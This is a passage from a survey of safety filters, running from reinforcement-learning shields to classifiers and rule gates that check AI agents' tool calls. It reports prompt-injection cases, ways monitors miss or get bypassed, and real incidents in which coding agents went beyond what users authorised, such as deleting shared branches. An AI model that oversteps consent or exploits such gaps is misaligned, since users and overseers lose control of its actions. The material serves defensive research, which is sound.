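*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as an attempt to transfer money. The predicates are yes-or-no tests of the situation, and the enforcement follows if all of them are true.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new colleague could have the same name. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its predicate is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and its enforcement is to ask the user to confirm. The agent can then pay the son without interruption but needs the user's confirmation to pay the colleague.

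A rule can also take effect when the environment changes or when the agent is about to finish. Besides asking the user, the system can end the task, run a predefined action, or show the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. For a self-driving car, the predefined action might be to stay farther from the vehicle in front.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and gave a coding agent 30 instructions for each kind. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. In a second test, a household robot completed none of its hazardous tasks with the rules on, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

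The researchers wrote these rules from the tests' descriptions of the hazards, so the results give little evidence of how well such rules catch hazards that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, the rules caught 87 per cent of the remaining risky code and 71 per cent of the household hazards.

Shell commands are hard to check with written rules because an agent can write the same command in many ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite a flaw in Claude Code that let attackers disguise a harmful command as one that only reads files. Their gate first decodes the command into a standard form. It then scores the command on its structure, the program it starts, the files it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. The gate lets commands with low scores run, blocks those with high scores and sends most of those in between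 to a model to judge.

In the main test, this gate wrongly flagged 0.91 per cent of harmless commands and took 2.3 milliseconds on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.6 per cent. A version without the model, which blocked every unclear command, scored 85.0 per cent and took 0.34 milliseconds. Neither version reads the conversation, so neither can check whether the user asked for a file to be deleted.

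### LeanGuard: rules with a proof

Some rules depend on what has already happened, such as whether a customer has confirmed a purchase. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. In their running example, a shop's agent handling an exchange reads an instruction that an attacker hid in a tool's output. The agent then proposes a call that would put the price difference on the attacker's gift card, without asking the customer.

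LeanGuard treats this call as untrusted data and collects its own evidence. An adapter program reads the shop's database and works out the facts needed to apply the rules, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a hidden note saying the customer has agreed has no effect. A genuine confirmation covers one exact call and can be used only once.

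LeanGuard then evaluates three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright. If p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, the decision is:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

The exchange has a permit because the agent may use that tool, but it fails two requirements because the customer hasn't confirmed and the gift card isn't on the account.

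Rules can refer to the past through three operators. ONCE is true if a matching event happened earlier, for example if the agent has already looked up this order. SINCE is true if a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. PREVIOUS applies only to the last relevant event.

The "no errors" term matters when data are missing. Suppose a rule requires that the customer has not exchanged the order before. If the order's record is missing, a program that doesn't check for missing records could find no earlier exchange and allow the call. LeanGuard counts the missing record as an error and rejects the call.

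If LeanGuard allows the call, it records the approval before the tool runs. If the connection fails partway, the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation, such as a refund, while it is unclear whether the first attempt worked.

The proof concerns the program that evaluates the rules. Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the rules separately, in linear temporal logic, which Alshiekh and colleagues also used for the water tank. They prove that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the definition does. Temporal logic normally describes the future, so they read the history from the newest event to the oldest, which turns "once" into "eventually" and "since" into "until". Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so calls don't have to wait for a new proof.

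A language model drafted the rules from the written policy and people corrected them, but the proof would not reveal any mistake left in that translation. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter supplies correct facts and that every call with consequences passes through the gate.

After a refusal, the agent receives the names of the broken rules and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search that repairs the call itself. It tries up to 32 edits that preserve the user's intent and returns the first one that it can prove the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes spending 70, the search can reduce this to 40 if the task allows spending less.

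The running gate does not use this search yet. The researchers tried it on 1,613 recorded refusals, 252 of which were due to the values of the call's arguments. The search found a proved repair for 88 of those 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair was to send a refund to the original payment method.

They tested the gate on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and a set of prompt-injection attacks called DTap.

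| Measure | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules define forbidden calls and block them. A language model that judged the same episodes against the shop's written policy flagged violations in 9.7 per cent of episodes without the gate and 6.5 per cent with the gate and feedback, though it flagged some of these by mistake.

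The agents completed far fewer harmless tasks on DTap because the researchers gave them permission to read but not to write, so most tasks that involved booking or changing something failed. In telecom, where tasks rarely need a write, the agents completed 75.3 per cent of harmless tasks with the gate and 75.1 per cent without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. None of the 289 attacks that still worked across all domains involved a call that changed anything. They did harm through what the agent told the customer, such as a false bill amount, which a tool-call gate does not check.

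### A model as the judge

Written rules cannot easily settle whether a vague request covers a particular action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) to be cleaned up, and the agent went on to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for such cases, which sorts calls into three tiers:

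1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed through narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, since the user can review them later through version control.
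3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. Calls that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. This second stage can release flagged calls but never checks the ones that passed, so it reduces false alarms but can't reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through, and may increase it.

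| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary calls came from Anthropic's staff. The overeager actions were real cases in which Claude went further than the user had authorised. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not consented to overwriting the change's history on the server.

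The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they could mislead the classifier with a persuasive claim that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. Without this text, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a search or made it up. Even so, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic restored the text. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

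When the classifier refuses a call, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than try to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Anthropic also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier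 is meant to refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the gate works, because even without the gate the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. The software developer Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Rehberger published an attack later that month that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs.

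OpenAI has a similar gate for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. A second agent reviews only Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. After 4 of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

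The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 83 per cent that Anthropic's classifier caught, because Anthropic's cases were real and the two companies used different tests. The Trajectory Labs evaluation shows more clearly what the reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command, and do not expect this kind of gate ever to give firm guarantees.

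### A person as the judge

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command or file change that no rule already allowed. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

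To find out how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

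The testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But developers would have to refuse several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

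Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and other engineers who want to approve any message to another person before Claude sends it.

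### What a refusal does to the next step

A refusal can end the task or let the agent try again. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to judge tool calls and used it to compare the two approaches. One version stopped as soon as it detected an attack. The other sent the guard's analysis back to the agent, which could then choose a different call. The table shows results on AgentDojo under prompt injection.

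| Response to an unsafe call | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen2.5-14B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 56.16% | 26.87% | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Stop the task | 0.95% | 20.79% | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Return feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Both versions stopped nearly all attacks, but agents that received feedback completed more tasks. GPT-4o did much better with feedback than with no gate, probably because the feedback identified the injected instruction and returned the agent to its original task. Feedback may not explain the whole difference between the two versions, since the one that stopped the task also had a separate filter on its inputs.

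The content of the feedback mattered too. On another benchmark, injected instructions succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B in 26 per cent of cases when the agent received only a safety rating, and in 7 per cent when it received the full analysis, including whether the call was linked to an attack.

LeanGuard found an effect in the same direction, but smaller. After a refusal with no explanation, the agent's next attempt at the action was the identical call, which was refused again, in 30 per cent of cases. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, this fell to 22 per cent. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the refused action properly in 48 cases, up from 34. Overall task completion rose by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

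Feedback might also help simply because it gives the agent a second try. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with a gate that combines ordinary code with a model. The code checks facts such as dates and amounts. The model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation. An answer counts against a call only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 per cent or less.

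As a control, the researchers flagged every record-changing call once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. In a single run of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 50 per cent with no gate, 50 per cent with the control, 68 per cent with the code checks alone and 72 per cent with the real gate. In a separate test with three runs per task, the control helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the real gate did. So GPT-4.1 improved only when it was told what was wrong, while gpt-oss-120b seems to have benefited mainly from a chance to revise its calls.

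If this gate flags a call and then flags the revised version, it lets the agent's third proposal run without a check. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets a forbidden call through if the agent proposes it three times. Claude Code also limits refusals, but after three in a row it passes the decision to the user.

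## Which placement preserves the safety guarantee?

A shield is proven to prevent forbidden calls from ever running, whether it acts before or after the agent chooses an action. A gate that stops checking on the third attempt cannot guarantee this.

### Why the proof does not depend on placement

Alshiekh and colleagues build both kinds of shield from the same winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can always avoid failure. The proof goes step by step:

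1. The run starts in a state inside W.
2. In every state inside W, at least one action is sure to lead to another state inside W.
3. A preemptive shield offers the agent only such actions. A post-posed shield passes such an action or substitutes one.
4. Either way, the executed action leads to a state inside W, and the argument starts again from step 2.

They give the proof only for preemptive shields and say that the reasoning for post-posed shields is similar. The proof depends only on which action the system executes, so it also covers a projection inside the policy, provided the projection always returns an action from the safe action set.

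Cano Córdoba shows that if some agent obeys the specification, a filter placed either before or after the choice of action can make any other agent obey it too. The filter before the choice allows exactly the actions that the obedient agent might take. The filter after the choice passes those actions and replaces any other action with one of them. According to the thesis, at most one correct filter before the choice interferes as little as possible. There may be several such filters after the choice, but they all reject the same proposals and differ only in what they substitute.

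A filter before the agent's choice works only if the agent picks from the filtered list. A mask enforces this, but a prompt asking a model not to use a tool does not. A filter after the choice works with any agent because it determines which actions run.

### When the model is wrong or learned

The proof assumes that the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. If the tank's real inflow could reach 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 before the three-second rule allowed the valve to close. A mask and an override would both allow this action, so neither placement would preserve the guarantee.

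*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* deals with systems for which nobody has a model, so a program builds one from the agent's experience during training. The program arranges recorded sequences of actions and outcomes as a tree, then merges states that have behaved alike. After one crash, it can therefore rule out similar actions the agent has never tried. Merging too readily would also rule out safe actions, so the program merges two states only if a long enough sequence of events has followed both. It treats actions with no record as safe because the agent could not explore otherwise.

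This shield is guaranteed to prevent every violation only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. The paper argues that this will eventually happen if the agent tries every available action and its training episodes are long enough to reach every state. In all seven tasks tested, the shield gave the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77 per cent compared with no shield, but in a task with two robots on a small grid, the average fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

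Shperberg and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, that an agent never makes the same catastrophic mistake twice. Their shield is a table of state-action pairs that have led to disaster, and it blocks the agent from repeating any of them. Several agents can share the table, so a fleet of cars can learn from one car's accident. The table doesn't prevent the first accident, and it only works when there are few enough distinct states for the agent to encounter the same one again. A car on a real road never returns to exactly the same state.

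Each entry must also record the action that made the disaster unavoidable, which may have come much earlier. For the car heading for the cliff, that action is holding its speed 45 metres from the edge. An entry for the last metre would be useless, because no action there could save the car. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this information, for example from a simulator or an accident investigation.

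A trained classifier could replace the table and recognise mistakes that no agent has made yet. But it can also forbid safe actions and allow a known mistake to happen again, so it loses even the weaker guarantee. The researchers suggest using the table to block known mistakes and the classifier to look for new ones.

Probabilistic shields allow some risk even when their model is correct. Pranger and Könighofer's threshold, for instance, applies to each decision separately, so an agent that repeatedly chooses actions whose risk is just under a 5 per cent threshold can face a much higher total risk.

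### When actions bypass the filter

A robot's commands usually reach its motors through one channel, so a filter on that channel covers them all. An agent on a computer can also act through programs its tools start, and these may keep running after the tool call ends.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured how many of these actions the available controls check. It listed 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight arrangements of controls. The controls sit in the harness (the program around the model that runs its tools), in a gateway between the harness and its tool servers, or in the kernel (the core of the operating system).

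The researchers then ran the same 15 test actions under each arrangement. The actions included tool calls, file writes, new processes, network connections and access to stored credentials. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's log. An action counted as checked if the control had made a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one.

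| Control | Paths it should check (of 15) | Test actions it checked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check in the harness | 5 | 7 |
| Permission check and gateway | 5 | 7 |
| Kernel control (ActPlane) | 13 | 7 |

Each of these arrangements checked fewer than half of the 15 actions. The permission check covered only the seven tool calls, even with a gateway added. The kernel control missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. Running both should cover 14 actions, although the researchers did not test this combination. The remaining action was a network message of a type that ActPlane does not monitor. In another arrangement, a block on direct outgoing connections stopped this message and the other direct network action.

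The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the middle column rests on analysis of the designs. Because the researchers replayed fixed actions instead of running a language model, the results do not show how often a real agent would take an unchecked path. "Checked" also does not mean that the control made the right decision.

This problem affects filters placed both before and after the choice. If a mask allows a model to start a program, the mask can't control what the program then does. A control in the kernel acts closer to the effect and can catch more, but it has less information. It can detect that a process opened a file, but not which tool call was responsible or what the user had asked for.

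In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) explicitly assume the missing condition in their proof: every change to the system must go through the gate. They try to enforce this by having the gate hold all the credentials that can change the system. After approving an action, the gate issues a temporary credential for that action alone. An agent that bypassed the gate could still send a request, but the cloud service would refuse it.

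### When the state changes after the check

A filter may also have to work with old information. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields for sensor data that arrive up to a fixed number of steps late. The shield works out every state the system could now be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In their driving model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step, so after a delay of three steps the shield must account for a pedestrian up to 3 metres from the last reported position.

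The shield also has to record its own recent commands, because a delayed reading alone isn't enough to determine whether the car is still safe. Suppose the latest reading puts the car 45 metres from the cliff at 20 metres per second, but the reading is a second old. The car can still stop in time if the last command was to brake fully, but not if it was to hold its speed.

These shields keep their guarantee as long as the real delay never exceeds the assumed maximum, but they have to be more cautious. In one test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it:

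| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

Late sensor data affect a mask and an override equally, but the time the agent takes to choose affects the mask more. A mask uses the state from before the agent starts choosing, whereas an override can use the state when the agent finishes. The difference is tiny for a controller that decides in milliseconds, but a language model may take several seconds, which gives the override a real advantage.

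Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found it widespread in ten open-source browser agents. For example, an advert may load while the agent is planning and cover the link the agent meant to click. A product's price could also rise above the user's limit after the agent has read the price, while the "buy" button stays the same.

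The proposed remedy is to monitor the page during planning and inspect the record of changes just before the click. If something relevant has changed, the program cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. The gap cannot be closed entirely, because browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while the agent decides. A gate that waits for a person's approval lengthens the gap unless it rechecks the facts after the person answers.

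The gap can also lie between two tool calls, as when an agent reads a calendar in one call and books a free slot in the next. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such cases and proposed three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing the check and the action into one tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together reduced the rate of these flaws in executed runs from 12 to 8 per cent. Fusing is the most thorough remedy where it is possible, because the system carries out both steps as one and nothing can change between them.

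### When there is no safe action to fall back on

An inaccurate model can leave a system with no safe action. This occasionally happened to the car in Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues' driving simulator, because their model rounded positions and speeds to whole steps. The car never broke the safety rule, perhaps because they had deliberately underestimated its braking ability.

A mask can fail badly when every action is forbidden. It gives all forbidden actions the same very low score, so they become equally likely. The agent then picks one at random, and the program reports no error. The default policy in Shperberg and colleagues' definition prevents this.

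The default action, used when the filter finds no safe action, also has to be safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* compared its shield with an earlier method called safe padding, which treats a state as unsafe if even one action there could cause harm. This rule is so strict that safe padding often found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

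A filter placed after action selection needs a fallback from the start, so its designer is less likely to forget one. Tool-call gates usually refuse the call, and He and Yu's gate also refuses if a check fails to finish or a component breaks down. But refusing is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the tank is at 98 litres, its valve has been open for three seconds, and the agent proposes closing it. A gate that broke down and refused the command would leave the valve open, and the tank could reach 100 litres a second later. Similarly, if an agent had taken a hospital's booking system offline for an update, a gate that refused the restart command would leave the system offline.

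### Rules about an action and guarantees about its effects

The water tank's shield links each action to its effect on the water level, so its guarantee covers the level. Most rules for tool calls cover only the form of the call, such as the tool's name, its arguments and the calls that came before. A proof that the gate applies such a rule correctly, like LeanGuard's, does not cover what happens in the system that receives the call.

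For example, a rule may allow emails to colleagues but not to outsiders. If a colleague's mailbox automatically forwards everything to an outside address, a permitted email can leak a confidential file. The gate has applied its rule correctly, but the rule doesn't cover forwarding.

He and Yu make this criticism of rule-based gates in general. In one of their examples, an agent issues a valid command to shut down a server but has not detected that the server runs a critical database. Their own gate checks the command against the system's real state and compares the agent's stated reason with live measurements. If the agent gives an overloaded processor as its reason for removing a server, but the processor is at 15 per cent, the gate blocks the command.

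This brings the guarantee closer to the effects, but it depends on another of their assumptions, that the gate has all the information needed to judge the action. That may be roughly true for one company's servers, but it cannot be true for an email that other people will read and act on.

Placement matters because a filter has different information at each point. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a call is well formed as the agent generates it. A gate that runs after the agent has chosen an action can also look up the exact account, file or server named in the call. Neither can guarantee anything about effects that its rules do not model.

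### Why a learned judge has an error rate

A shield's proof covers every state and action in its model, but a language model that judges tool calls has no such proof. Its developers train it on examples and measure its average accuracy on other examples. That average does not guarantee that the next verdict will be correct, and an attacker can look for cases where the judge fails. A network that predicts masks has the same weakness.

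Even a low error rate adds up. If a judge misses each dangerous action with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k dangerous actions gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

Claude Code's classifier missed 17 per cent of the overeager actions in Anthropic's first test. The table compares that rate with two much lower ones.

| Miss rate | 10 dangerous actions | 100 dangerous actions | 1,000 dangerous actions |
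|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance of missing any of 1,000 dangerous actions below 1 per cent, the judge could miss only about one in 100,000. These figures count only dangerous actions. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent would make about a million calls before it proposed 1,000 dangerous ones. A company with many agents could make that many calls quickly.

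The assumption that a judge's mistakes are independent is doubtful, because they often share a cause. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier wrongly assumed that the user had consented, and it would probably repeat that mistake in similar cases.

Suppose a judge always misses 17 per cent of the kinds of dangerous action and always catches the rest. If an agent proposes ten actions of one randomly chosen kind, there is a 17 per cent chance that all ten get through, and otherwise none do. If the judge instead had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each action, the chance of at least one getting through would be 84 per cent. The average number of misses is 1.7 in both cases. Assuming independence can also understate the risk, because an agent that rewords its proposal after each refusal may find a version the judge accepts sooner than it would by chance.

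A second judge also helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two judges each miss 17 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only about 3 per cent of those actions would get past both. If the judges share weaknesses, for example because they are built on the same model, up to 17 per cent could get past both.

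## What does each placement cost in performance?

A judge that refused every tool call would never miss a dangerous one, but the agent would complete no tasks. Other filters involve milder versions of this trade-off, and researchers disagree about how much of it is avoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a least restrictive filter does not limit the performance an agent can reach in the long run. The common view, for which the paper cites four earlier papers, is that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and limit performance.

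### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

The proof concerns a filter φ that knows Ω*, the largest possible safe set. In every state s in Ω*, the filter has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

Oh and colleagues treat this filter as part of the environment. In the resulting "filtered" decision process, the agent may propose anything, but the next state and the reward both depend on φ(s, a). The theorem makes three claims about this process:

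1. The system never leaves Ω* during training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.
2. An algorithm that is proven to converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

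The first two claims follow from the same arguments that Alshiekh and colleagues used for shields.

For the third claim, suppose an agent has three actions. The first is unsafe, the second leads to a return of 4 and the third to a return of 3. The filter replaces the first action with the third. An agent that could choose only safe actions would compare 4 and 3. In the filtered process, the agent compares 3, 4 and 3. The best value is 4 either way, because the override adds a duplicate of a safe option and takes none away. In general,

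max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

where Q is the return to expect from an action. The best return from each state depends on the best returns from the states that can follow, through a relation called the Bellman equation. Since the two maxima agree in every state, both problems have the same Bellman equation. With a discount factor below 1 it has only one solution, so the best returns are the same.

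Markgraf and colleagues had earlier used similar reasoning to compare one filter in two positions. Oh and colleagues compare a filter with the best return that any safe agent could achieve. A mask built from Ω* leaves the agent the same safe actions, so the agent's best achievable return is also the same.

The theorem requires the filter to use the largest safe set, every training episode to start inside that set, and the environment, rewards and filter to stay the same over time. The filter must also stay on after training, and the learning algorithm's usual requirements, such as enough exploration, must hold with the filter in place.

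The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns, and it compares the filtered agent only with safe agents. If a drone could save a minute by crossing a forbidden zone, the filter still makes its trip a minute longer.

### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for this kind of research. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall.

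The standard method for computing the largest safe set exactly does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations contained 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate how safe each state was and to act as the fallback. One filter relied on the estimate alone. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could safely stop.

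The agent with the simulating filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The agent whose filter relied on the estimate had some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as those of soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm without a filter. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned much faster and ended with a clearly higher return.

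An unfiltered agent could have driven just as the filtered one did, so its lower return means it had learned a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered car kept heading for the wall because it was rewarded for speed, and a violation there ended the episode. The filter kept the car on the track, so more of its experience was useful. The benefit was smaller in the goal task, where the car often had a clear path without the filter's help.

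Training the filter's fallback took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. A designer can reuse a filter for other tasks, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

### What excessive caution costs

The theorem does not cover a filter with a smaller safe set, but the same reasoning applies. The agent can still obtain every action that the filter allows, so the best policy it can learn, however long it trains, is the best one within the smaller set.

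If the robot that starts 2 metres from a wall must reach a charger 16 centimetres from the wall, a barrier function with α = 0.5 makes it take about 5 seconds, however well it has learned the task. With α = 2, it takes about 1.3 seconds if it can drive at 4 metres per second. Neither setting would slow it down if the charger were on the other side of the room. The performance lost to caution therefore depends on whether the best safe behaviour lies near the edge of the safe set.

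### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Agents may learn better with one filter than with another, even if both allow the same best return. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moved in a vertical plane. All three filters used the same safe set, and the researchers averaged the results over five learning algorithms.

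No filtered agent broke a safety limit, while the unfiltered agents did so even after their performance had levelled off. The drone task showed the differences between the filters more clearly. Replacement with random safe actions gave the highest reward on average, ahead of projection and masking. It also intervened less often than projection. (The researchers measured the mask's influence by the size of the safe action set, so its intervention rate isn't directly comparable.)

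They offer several explanations. Random replacement makes the agent try all parts of the safe action set, whereas projection puts every corrected action on that set's boundary. Actions on the boundary often lead to states with few safe actions, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with very few safe choices. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback.

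The continuous mask removed some safe actions along with the unsafe ones because it needs a centred box. It did well on the pendulum, which has a single action, but had mixed results on the drone. This weakness is specific to that mask, and the researchers found masking easy to build and effective for agents that choose from a list.

The ranking also comes from agents trained without a penalty for unsafe proposals, which puts projection at a disadvantage. Because of action aliasing, such agents have little incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions.

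Other experiments had mixed results. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites one driving study in which masking learned slightly faster than projection, and another in which projection reached the goal more often. The masked agent in the second study could choose from only three actions, which may explain why it reached the goal less often.

In the benchmark, filtered agents learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, and they performed better early in training. They had fewer actions to explore, although an unfiltered agent can sometimes learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions.

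### Adding the shield during or after training

The agents in that benchmark trained with their filters on. A designer can instead train an agent without a filter and add one when the agent is deployed. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared the two approaches in five simulated systems, including a voltage converter, an oil pump and a car with cruise control. They call the approaches pre-shielding and post-shielding, but "pre" and "post" here refer to whether the filter is added before or after training, not before or after the agent selects each action.

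The cruise-control agent had to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing, and lower costs indicate better performance. When the shield rejected an action, there were sometimes several safe substitutes, so the researchers also tested different ways of choosing among them.

| When the shield was added | How it chose a substitute | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
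| After training | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
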